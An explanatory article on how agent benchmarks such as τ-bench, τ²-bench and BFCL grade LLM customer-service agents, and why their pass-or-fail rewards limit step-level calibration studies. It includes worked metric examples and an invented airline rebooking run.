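# Benchmarks for fine-grained uncertainty calibration in LLM-based agents

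## Agents, confidence and calibration

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when it acts over several steps, calling software tools and exchanging messages with a user until the task ends. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds, just as it rains on about 80% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Most agent benchmarks grade only the finished task. A fine-grained calibration benchmark would test the agent's confidence at points during the task.

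### A customer-service agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on airline customer service. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see.

If the customer wants a different flight, the agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, then looks up the booking. The policy forbids changing flights on a basic economy ticket, so the agent should refuse such a request, but it may offer to cancel and rebook. More than 24 hours after booking, a customer with a basic economy ticket can cancel only with travel insurance and a health or weather reason, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Before making a change the policy allows, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. The booking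 software checks none of these rules, so if an agent misreads the policy and submits a forbidden change, the software will carry it out.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast a coding assistant, whose user reviews the output before it takes effect, with a customer-service chatbot, whose output is the final action. In their view, if nobody can predict which tasks an agent will fail, a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for an agent that acts on its own. If the chatbot's operator could tell which conversations the agent would probably get wrong, it could pass those to a person and let the agent handle the rest.

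Getting this wrong can have legal consequences. According to *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invent. Handing every conversation to staff would defeat the purpose of the agent, and slow handoffs are becoming a liability too. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from January 1, 2027, California businesses must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back.

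### Steps, trajectories and confidence

A step, which many papers call a "turn", is one action by the agent and the observation it receives in return. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the action at step $i$ as $A_i$ and the observation as $O_i$. An action might be a tool call or a message, and an observation might be a database record or the customer's answer. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. When it ends, the benchmark gives it a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Oh and colleagues also track the state of the environment, which consists of the interaction log and the database. The agent sees the log in full but sees the database only through its tools.

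Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a step or a whole task will succeed. The agent may state it, or an evaluator may compute it from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated runs.

The first is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Write $y=1$ for success, $y=0$ for failure and $c$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

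$$P(y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the confidence takes.}$$

The second is discrimination, or how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an agent that gives 0.02 to every success and 0.01 to every failure discriminates perfectly.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous requests

The classical theory of uncertainty distinguishes two reasons an agent can be unsure. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model does not know, so more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from unclear or random data, and further learning does not remove it. For the airline agent, an unread fare class is a source of epistemic uncertainty, and the agent should look it up. If a customer asks for a "later" flight without saying whether that means later the same day or on another date, the uncertainty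 is aleatoric, and the agent should ask.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, turn this into a calculation. They have a model propose several readings of what the user wants, and they estimate for each reading how the agent's probability spreads over possible next actions. Entropy, which measures that spread, then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between readings}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt left within a reading}}$$

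Here $p_k$ is the distribution over actions under reading $k$, $K$ is the number of readings and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$. Suppose "later" has two readings. If the agent would certainly search today's flights under one and tomorrow's under the other, the total is one bit, all of it disagreement, and the agent should ask. If instead the agent is split evenly between changing the flight and refusing under both readings, the total is again one bit but the disagreement is zero. Asking about the date would not help, and the agent should check the record.

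In 19,022 step-level events from τ-bench, Li and colleagues found that 89.1% of cases concerned information held in the world (records, policy constraints, whether an action is valid) and 10.9% concerned information held by the user. The user share may well be higher among real customers, because Yao and colleagues wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible.

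The classical labels, aleatoric and epistemic, fit agents badly. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the distinction between irreducible and reducible uncertainty breaks down once a system can ask questions. Uncertainty about an ambiguous request is irreducible if the system must answer at once, but an agent that can write back to the user can reduce it. They also cite experiments in which standard estimates of the two kinds, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two numbers carried nearly the same information. They propose treating underspecification, where the user has left out part of the task or its context, as a separate kind of uncertainty. The labels also depend on what the formula above averages over. Li and colleagues average over plausible readings and label disagreement between them aleatoric,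 whereas the usual version averages over plausible models and counts their disagreement as epistemic. For an agent, it seems more useful to ask who has the missing information. A single confidence of 0.6 is not enough to determine that, since either kind of uncertainty could produce it.

### Three measures on ten predictions

Suppose an airline agent handles ten requests and gives a confidence for each. We can calculate the usual measures by hand from these invented results.

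| Confidence | Requests | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the success rate and the mean confidence, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

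$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten bins of equal width, each row of the table falls into its own bin. The gaps are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.16, where a perfect score is 0.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition left the binning ambiguous. In the example, grouping the same predictions into two bins, split at 0.5, merges the first two rows. Their mean confidence and success rate are then both 0.75, because the agent's overconfidence in one row cancels its underconfidence in the other, and ECE drops to 0.04.

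The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The three rows contribute 0.84, 0.84 and 0.08, which sum to 1.76, for a score of 0.176. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score. If the true chance of success is $p$, stating $c$ gives an expected squared error of $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $c=p$.

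AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{\#\{c_i>c_j\}+\tfrac12\,\#\{c_i=c_j\}}{n_{\text{success}}\times n_{\text{failure}}}$$

The counts are over all pairs of a success $i$ and a failure $j$. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the two are tied in 6, and the failure has the higher confidence in 3. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (15 + 0.5 × 6)/24 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

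Rabanser and colleagues report one minus ECE and one minus the Brier score, so higher is better for every metric. Their printed AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, which would give this example an AUROC of 0.625. Agents that state confidence in round numbers produce many ties, so it helps to check how ties are counted before comparing results.

Six of the ten requests succeeded, so a forecaster who always predicts the base rate of 0.6 puts all ten predictions in one bin, where mean confidence and success rate are both 0.6. This forecast has an ECE of zero, but it is useless to the operator, who can only hand over all ten requests or none. With the agent's original confidences, handing over every request below 0.5 would have caught two of the four failures and left all six successes with the agent. The last line of the next table shows the opposite fault, produced by halving each of the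 agent's original confidences.

| Forecast | ECE (ten bins) | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own numbers | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| The agent's numbers, halved | 0.32 | 0.269 | 0.75 |

Halving the confidences doubles ECE but leaves their ranking unchanged. The Brier score responds to both miscalibration and poor separation of easy cases from hard ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recall from the older forecasting literature that it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for that separation, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the agent's own numbers, this is 0.026 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.176. For the constant forecast, the penalty and credit are both zero, so the score is 0.240. Any confidence signal worth using has to score below 0.240, and the halved numbers do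 not, even though they rank cases better than the constant forecast does.

The two faults also differ in how easily an operator can repair them. An operator can learn from past outcomes that an agent reporting 0.9 confidence succeeds only 75% of the time, and can rescale its scores to correct for this. But rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the ranking. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration was noticeably better in the recent ones. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

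### From single answers to trajectories

These measures were developed for single predictions. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers that take one image or document and return one label. They found that a 110-layer network was far more confident than its accuracy justified, while the confidence of an older 5-layer design roughly matched its accuracy. Most research on language models has likewise used one question and one answer. Oh and colleagues call this a static system, because no new information arrives after the initial prompt.

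A person can ignore a wrong answer to a trivia question, but may be unable to restore a reservation that an agent wrongly cancelled. The confidence an agent needs therefore depends on the action. A confidence of 0.7 is ample for a flight search but probably too low for a cancellation. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that two situations with the same estimated risk can call for different responses if the agent could recover from failure in only one of them.

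The agent also gains information during the task. When the customer first asks for a later flight, a 50% chance of success may be a fair estimate. Once the customer has named a date and the record shows a ticket that permits changes, 95% may be fair. Both estimates can be well calibrated when the agent gives them, and a good agent raises its chance of success by asking questions and looking things up. A confidence estimate taken only at the end misses this change and comes too late to stop a cancellation halfway through the task. Tools also sometimes return stale or incorrect information.

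Errors also carry forward. If the agent misreads the fare class at its second step, every later step builds on the mistake, and each may look sensible given what came before. Even without that effect, small risks add up. Lin and colleagues calculate that an agent whose every step succeeds with probability 0.99 completes a 10-step run about 90% of the time, a 50-step run 61% of the time and a 100-step run 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. Neither assumption holds for real agents, because one error makes others more likely and an agent can often retry a failed tool call. High confidence at each step is therefore not enough to determine how likely the task is to succeed.

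*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) adapted three families of confidence-estimation methods from single answers to whole trajectories and tested them with five models on four tool-use datasets. The methods often gave useful warnings of failure, but no family was reliable across every model and domain.

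## What agent benchmarks record and what a pass-or-fail grade hides

Calibration compares confidence with outcomes, so a calibration study cannot be more fine-grained than the outcomes its benchmark provides. Agent benchmarks usually save the whole trajectory but give it only one grade. For example, calibration studies have used τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench) and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) with one label per task.

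### How τ-bench grades a conversation

Yao and colleagues wrote each τ-bench task in two parts, both hidden from the agent: the simulated customer's instructions and a list of the database changes a correct agent would make. The airline domain has six tools that can make such changes, and the other domain, an online shop with 50 products and 1,000 orders, has seven.

In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. A correct agent makes one change to the database, returning the bottle, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64. A language model writes the customer's messages, so their wording varies from run to run. When that model sends a stop signal, the conversation ends and grading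 begins.

The reward is a product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0,1\}$$

The first term is 1 if the final database exactly matches the one the listed changes would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information as literal text. The agent can look up records in any order and phrase its replies as it likes.

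Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the return without getting the explicit yes that the policy requires and still receive a reward of 1. One of their experiments also suggests that an agent can often pass without using the policy much. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, apparently because common sense is enough for most shop requests. On the airline tasks, where the rules on fares and baggage are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A pass in retail is therefore weak evidence that the agent checked the rules, and even weaker evidence that it had good grounds for confidence.

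Because the outcome varies between runs, Yao and colleagues repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all succeed. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which they then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials gets 0.75 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=2$, 0.25 for $k=3$ and 0 for $k=4$. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

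Repeated trials are useful for calibration. If an agent solves a task in about three-quarters of its attempts, it should state a confidence of roughly 0.75 before it begins. But the trials don't show where the failed attempts went wrong.

### τ²-bench and its five checks

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the airline and retail domains and adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The simulated customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for inspecting it or changing its settings, such as one that turns airplane mode on and off. The agent can change the customer's account but has to talk the customer through any repair on the phone itself.

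Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks with a program. Each task combines small faults, and each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it, and assertions that check whether it is gone. The combinations produced 2,285 tasks, of which they kept 114, balanced across problem types and numbers of faults.

τ²-bench has five kinds of check, and each task specifies which of them count. Bouchard and Chauhan describe how the software carries them out:

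- **Database state.** The grader replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database, and the result must exactly match the state that the reference actions produce.
- **Environment assertions.** Small programs test the final state, for instance whether the phone has service.
- **Required actions.** Every reference tool call must appear in the trajectory with the right arguments, in any order.
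- **Communicated information.** Each required piece of text must appear in some message from the agent.
- **Natural-language assertions.** A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the transcript and decides whether the agent behaved as the task requires.

The reward for a task is $r=\prod_{j\in C} z_j$, where $C$ is the set of checks that count for the task and $z_j$ is 1 if check $j$ passes and 0 if it fails. The reward is therefore 0 if any check fails. It is also 0 if the conversation doesn't end properly, for example because it hits the step limit.

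| Task set | Tasks | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | Database state, plus required information in 6 tasks |
| τ²-bench retail | 114 | Database state, plus a language model's judgement in 40 tasks |
| τ²-bench telecom | 114 | Environment assertions, plus required actions in 20 tasks |
| BFCL multi-turn | 200 | State of the simulated systems and results of tool calls |

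The counts come from Bouchard and Chauhan. Barres and colleagues list 115 retail tasks and say that telecom uses only assertions, so the benchmark has presumably changed slightly since they described it.

Researchers can recover some information by reporting the checks separately. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives separate rates for the database and communication checks on the airline and retail tasks. This distinguishes an agent that changed the wrong record from one that failed to tell the customer something. It is of limited help on the airline tasks, because 44 of the 50 don't require the agent to communicate any particular information, and the database check alone decides the grade for those 44.

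Barres and colleagues also tried to separate failures of reasoning from failures of communication. They ran the telecom tasks in a mode with no customer, where the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools. Working through a customer instead lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. These are average effects, so they don't show whether communication caused any particular failure.

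### The multi-turn tasks in BFCL

BFCL began as a test of single function calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks whether a call is valid by parsing its structure, which lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. Version 3 added multi-turn tasks, and version 4 added web search and memory, according to the version history in PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

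In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the user's messages are fixed in advance, not generated by a simulated user. The agent works on simulated systems, such as a file system or a travel-booking service. It can make several tool calls between one user message and the next. In BFCL, a turn is a user message and everything the agent does before the next one, so one turn can contain several steps.

According to the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, the grader checks at the end of each turn whether the simulated systems are in the state that a set of reference calls would produce. This check doesn't work when the user only wants to look something up, because the state stays the same whether or not the agent does the work. A response check covers those requests by requiring the results of the reference calls to appear among the results the agent obtained. The agent passes the task only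 if it passes at every turn.

Oh and colleagues class BFCL as a milestone-level benchmark, one that grades several intermediate points, presumably because of these checks between messages. The grader then merges the intermediate verdicts into an official pass-or-fail verdict on the whole task. Bouchard and Chauhan use this merged verdict, which gives them 200 labels for 200 tasks. A researcher who kept the intermediate verdicts could trace a failure to one user request, though not to one call within it. The first failed check is the informative one, because an error in the state usually persists and later checks will probably fail too.

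BFCL's multi-turn tasks still produce plenty of failures to study. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a paper on training small models to use tools, cites a score of 60% for GPT-5.5 on the basic multi-turn set. It also reports that two 8-billion-parameter models tied at 68% on that set but were 47.5 points apart on τ²-bench. A pass therefore means something different on each benchmark, and a confidence signal fitted to an agent's success rate on one could be far off on the other.

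### A rebooking in eight steps

Suppose a simulated customer holds a basic economy ticket for a 9 a.m. flight on May 20 and wants to fly that evening instead. The customer has hidden instructions to keep the booking if the airline can't change it. The policy forbids the change, so a correct agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. In this invented run, the agent states at each step how confident it is that the step is right.

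| Step | Agent's action | Reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the user ID and reservation number | Customer gives both and mentions having "an economy ticket" | 0.98 |
| 2 | Looks up the reservation | Record shows basic economy | 0.97 |
| 3 | Searches for evening flights on May 20 | Two flights have seats | 0.96 |
| 4 | Tells the customer that the ticket can be changed and offers both flights | Customer picks the 7 p.m. flight | 0.70 |
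| 5 | Asks how the customer wants to pay the difference | Customer chooses a gift card | 0.90 |
| 6 | Lists the details and asks for a yes | Customer says yes | 0.92 |
| 7 | Submits the change | Booking software accepts it | 0.88 |
| 8 | Confirms the new flight | Customer says thanks and ends the conversation | 0.95 |

The final database contains a changed reservation, so the reward is 0. That grade is correct for the task, but it is a poor measure of how good the eight confidences were.

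#### Which step failed

The agent's first three steps were correct, but at step 4 it wrongly told the customer that the ticket could be changed, and at step 7 it wrote the mistake into the database. If an evaluator copies the final grade to every step, all eight count as failures and the confidences get a Brier score of 0.83. The heaviest penalty then falls on step 1, where the agent was almost certain and correct. If only steps 4 and 7 count as wrong, the score is 0.16. If everything from step 4 onwards counts as wrong, because the later steps all served a forbidden change, it is 0.48. Choosing between the last two requires a definition of a correct step, which the final reward doesn't provide.

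Yao and colleagues had to read the transcripts to find out why the agent failed. They examined 40 failed retail conversations by GPT-4o, all with a reward of 0. Four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then fixed. The agent caused the other 36 failures. In 55% of those, it supplied a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it chose the wrong kind of action, usually because it had misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it handled only part of a longer request.

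These errors call for doubt about different things. An agent that picks the wrong lamp from a large inventory should have been unsure about one argument of one call. If an agent forgets the second half of a request, every step it took may have been right, but it should have been unsure whether the task was finished before it stopped.

#### When the agent should have known

The agent had the information it needed after step 2, when the record showed basic economy. Its confidence dipped to 0.70 at step 4, when doubt was reasonable. An operator rule to pause whenever confidence fell below 0.75 would have stopped the agent before it promised anything. Its confidence then rose again as the conversation went smoothly, although nothing had made the change allowed.

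A second agent might take the same eight actions but report a confidence of 0.95 for the first seven steps and 0.30 for the last. It would report low confidence only after the change had gone through. Its average confidence over the run would be 0.87, against 0.91 for the first agent. An evaluator who compared only this average with the final reward would rate the second agent slightly better, because it was less confident on a task that failed.

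In a pilot study on τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the current action was correct. τ²-bench has no step labels to check these probabilities against, so the researchers averaged them over each trajectory and compared the average with the final reward. They conclude that predicting only whether a task will eventually fail discards information that would make an uncertainty estimate more useful.

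#### Whether the error could be undone

Through step 6, the database had not changed. The agent could still have apologised, explained the rule, left the booking alone and earned a reward of 1. Accurate confidence therefore mattered most at step 7, because the change might be hard to undo. At a real airline, another passenger might take the old seat within minutes. Even in a simulation, moving the customer back could leave extra payments on the record, which would make the comparison with the correct database fail.

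Very different errors can get the same reward. An agent gets 0 whether it omits a tracking number the customer asked for or cancels the wrong order. An agent that makes a wrong change and then completely reverses it can get 1, as can an agent that never made the mistake. Because the grade doesn't record the kind of error, an evaluator can't use it to test whether an agent takes more care before a cancellation than before a search.

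#### Who or what caused it

Most people would blame the agent here because it had both the policy and the record, even though the customer described the ticket wrongly in step 1 and the booking software accepted a change that the airline's rules forbid. Blame is harder to assign in other failures. Suppose the agent had correctly refused the change, and the simulated customer had then ignored its own instructions and asked for a cancellation that the policy allowed. The agent would have cancelled the reservation and received the same 0.

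Simulated customers make mistakes like this fairly often. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a set from τ²-bench, where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations with any customer error | Conversations with a critical customer error | GPT-4.1's failure rate as the agent |
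|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% | 44% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% | 66% |

If the reviewed conversations were typical of GPT-4.1's runs, critical customer errors would account for about 30% of failures on airline tasks, 46% in retail and only 9% in telecom. The telecom share is probably lower because the simulated phone limits what the customer can do. These are rough estimates from 50 to 100 conversations per domain, but they suggest that nearly half of an agent's recorded failures in retail could have begun with the customer.

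An agent that is justifiably 95% sure of its own work will look overconfident whenever the simulated customer spoils the task. It is reasonable to expect the agent's confidence to allow for unreliable customers if that confidence is about the whole task, but not if it is about whether the agent's own action was correct. Bouchard and Chauhan used the same simulated customer for every model to make comparisons fair, but they warn that its errors still add noise to the labels.

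#### What a pass can hide

A reward of 1 can mislead too. In the rebooking task, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent that refused every request would pass without opening the record. If it also reported 0.95 confidence throughout, it would look well calibrated on this task. An agent that checked the fare, explained the rule and reported the same confidence would get the same score, though only this agent would have a reason for its confidence.

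### A survey of 44 benchmarks

τ-bench and τ²-bench are typical in giving one grade per trajectory. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and sorted them by how finely they grade. They found 30 (68%) that grade the trajectory once at the end, 10 (23%) that grade intermediate milestones, and 4 (9%) that grade every step. The milestone group includes BFCL, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate AI research.

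The four in the finest category are Mind2Web, API-Bank, Clembench and Agent-as-a-Judge, and they label quite different things:

- **Mind2Web** consists of recordings of people completing tasks on websites. The label for each step is the element of the page that the person chose and what they did with it, such as clicking or typing.
- **API-Bank** consists of conversations annotated with the tool calls that the assistant should make. An evaluator compares the model's calls with the annotated ones.
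- **Clembench** has models play word and picture games. A program acting as game master checks each move against the rules.
- **Agent-as-a-Judge** gives coding agents a list of requirements for each project, and a second agent inspects the work to decide whether each requirement has been met.

None of these four could directly replace step labels on a benchmark like τ²-bench. API-Bank is the closest in subject matter. In Mind2Web, the model continues from the recorded person's steps instead of its own, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the rest of the task. In Clembench's games, a legal move can still be a bad one. Agent-as-a-Judge labels requirements, and could arguably belong in the milestone category. So fewer than four benchmarks may be able to test an agent's confidence at each action.

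The survey is small, and Oh and colleagues don't present it as exhaustive. They looked at benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026, mainly preprints with at least one citation, and also consulted the proceedings of machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The citation requirement makes very recent benchmarks less likely to appear. They covered only problem-solving ability and excluded safety and trustworthiness, although the list includes two safety benchmarks, ST-WebAgentBench and SafeAgentBench. They also assigned each benchmark to a single category, which hides cases like BFCL, where the grader computes more than the headline score shows. The percentages are therefore rough, but reclassifying a few benchmarks would not change the finding that step-level grading is rare.

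Benchmarks released since then may be somewhat better. *T1-Bench* (June 2026), a customer-service benchmark, claims to provide fine-grained evaluation of an agent's behaviour and tool use. It uses fixed datasets and tools that really run, so conversations can be reproduced. This makes steps easier to label, but someone still has to decide which steps were right.

Oh and colleagues give several reasons for the scarcity. Trajectories can exceed a hundred steps, which makes labelling them by hand slow. A strong language model could label them instead, but running one over many long trajectories is expensive. The tasks also have complicated policies, and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand how a task is set up.

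These obstacles seem less serious for customer-service tasks than for long software or research projects. Yao and colleagues capped each τ-bench conversation at 30 agent actions, so one run of the 50 airline tasks contains at most 1,500 actions to label. Annotators need to learn only one airline policy for all 50 tasks. Barres and colleagues had people check every customer message in about 200 conversations, with two reviewers for each. Labelling the agent's steps would involve a similar amount of reading, but it would be harder because reviewers would have to judge decisions under the policy.

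### The case for grading only the outcome

Most benchmarks grade only the outcome, for good reasons. Yao and colleagues argue that a real agent can solve the same task in many ways, so judging its conduct would normally require people, whose judgements are subjective and noisy. They wrote tasks with only one correct final database so that a simple comparison could replace those judgements. A grade based on the final state also doesn't penalise an agent for taking an unusual route, whereas step labels easily can, particularly when they come from a single recorded solution.

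Outcome grades are also cheap. Barres and colleagues estimate that running every task in all three τ²-bench domains once costs about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the customer. Grading the results by comparing two databases adds almost nothing. Two hours of an annotator's time could easily cost more than the run.

The claim that grading is objective is strongest for tasks graded only on the database, and weaker for the 40 retail tasks where a language model's judgement can decide the result. Even an exact comparison can give the wrong grade if the reference answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, identifies the central assumption that the grader's verdict matches the true outcome, and looks for cases where it doesn't.

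Customers mostly care about the result, which supports grading agents by outcome. A passenger who ends up on the right flight won't mind that the agent searched the wrong date first. But customers also care whether the agent asked before spending their money, and τ-bench's reward can miss that. Operators also need a warning early enough to hand the conversation to a person.

How much the missing detail matters depends on what the confidence is about. If an agent states a probability that the whole task will succeed, the final reward is the right thing to compare it with, even if the agent states it at step 4. A benchmark can therefore test forecasts made during a task without labelling any steps. But each run provides only one outcome, and a single failure can't show whether 0.70 was a sensible forecast at that point. An evaluator needs many comparable cases, and the benchmarks are small.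 Bouchard and Chauhan studied 20 combinations of model and task set, and 8 of them had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures.

If the confidence is about the current action, the reward is the wrong target, and more runs won't fix that, because a correct lookup is still correct when the conversation fails. Partly for this reason, Bouchard and Chauhan recommend labeling individual steps in future work. Those labels would also let researchers compare confidence across types of action and families of tools.

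## What it means for one step to be right, and how steps get labelled

A step label is a judgement of whether one step was right, so it depends on what "right" means. In the rebooking run, where the agent promised and then made a change that the airline forbids, sensible definitions give different labels to four of the eight steps.

### Three definitions

Under the simplest definition, a step is right if it meets its local goal. A look-up must fetch the record the agent needed, a message must be true, and a change must comply with the policy.

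Lin and colleagues contrast this with a survival definition, under which a step is right if at least one possible route to success remains after it.

The remaining option replaces yes or no with a number: the probability that the task will succeed if the agent carries on from that point. Write $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to and including step $t$, and $Y=1$ for success. Then

$$V_t = P(Y=1 \mid h_t),$$

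and the difference $V_t - V_{t-1}$ measures how much step $t$, together with the reply it received, helped or hurt.

The next table applies all three to the rebooking run. The probabilities are invented, and the table assumes that the agent can't fully undo a submitted change.

| Step | Agent's action | Local goal met | Success still possible | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the user ID and reservation number | Yes | Yes | 0.70 |
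| 2 | Looks up the reservation | Yes | Yes | 0.72 |
| 3 | Searches for evening flights | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| 4 | Says the ticket can be changed | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| 5 | Asks how the customer wants to pay | Yes | Yes | 0.20 |
| 6 | Lists the details and asks for a yes | Yes | Yes | 0.15 |
| 7 | Submits the change | No | No | 0 |
| 8 | Confirms the new flight | Yes | No | 0 |

Local-goal labels are the easiest to assign. Anyone with the policy and the reservation record can see at step 4 that the agent's statement is false, without waiting for the conversation to end. These labels also concern something the agent could have known when it acted. Their weakness is that they don't determine the outcome, since a run can succeed despite a wrong step or fail even though every step looked right on its own.

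Survival labels do combine into the final outcome, because the task succeeds exactly when every step is labelled "right". But an observer can't assign them by looking at each step alone, since they depend on what could happen later. Lin and colleagues describe the choice as a trade between labels that can be assigned locally and labels that combine into the final outcome. Survival labels are also very lenient. The false promise at step 4 counts as right because the agent could still have apologised, so an agent would score worse for doubting that promise. Once success becomes impossible, every later step is labelled wrong too, so the labels for a whole run show only the step at which the task was lost.

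The probability of eventual success is more informative. It falls from 0.68 to 0.25 at step 4, which correctly marks the promise as the most damaging mistake before the change itself. It is also what an agent should report if asked how likely the task is to succeed. However, it depends on the agent and the customer as much as on the step. After the same promise, it would be higher for a more careful agent that might check the fare again before submitting anything. The probability can also fall after a correct step, such as a look-up that reveals the case is harder than it seemed.

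Local-goal labels therefore suit a confidence about the current action, and the probability of eventual success suits a forecast for the whole task.

### Variants that annotators use

Researchers have modified these definitions to make them easier to apply. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each step one of three labels: +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is incorrect or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as a valid request to a web page that turns out to be missing. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task.

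In the rebooking run, this rule labels steps 4 to 8 all "wrong". Annotators don't have to decide whether a polite question about payment is "right" when the payment is for a forbidden change. But one mistake produces five "wrong" labels, so a dataset built this way contains fewer independent errors than "wrong" labels.

Other researchers look for a single step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)=1$ mean that run $\tau$ failed, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later actions adjusted to fit. The label goes to the earliest such step:

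$$t^{*}=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

For the rebooking, $t^{*}=4$. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) aim to mark what they call the first unrecoverable failure, which is close to the survival definition. Their working rule, though, is to mark the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. That is again step 4, because the agent never took back its promise, although it could have done so until just before step 7. The rule can therefore mark a failure several steps before recovery becomes impossible, and a warning during those steps would still have helped.

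### When several actions are right

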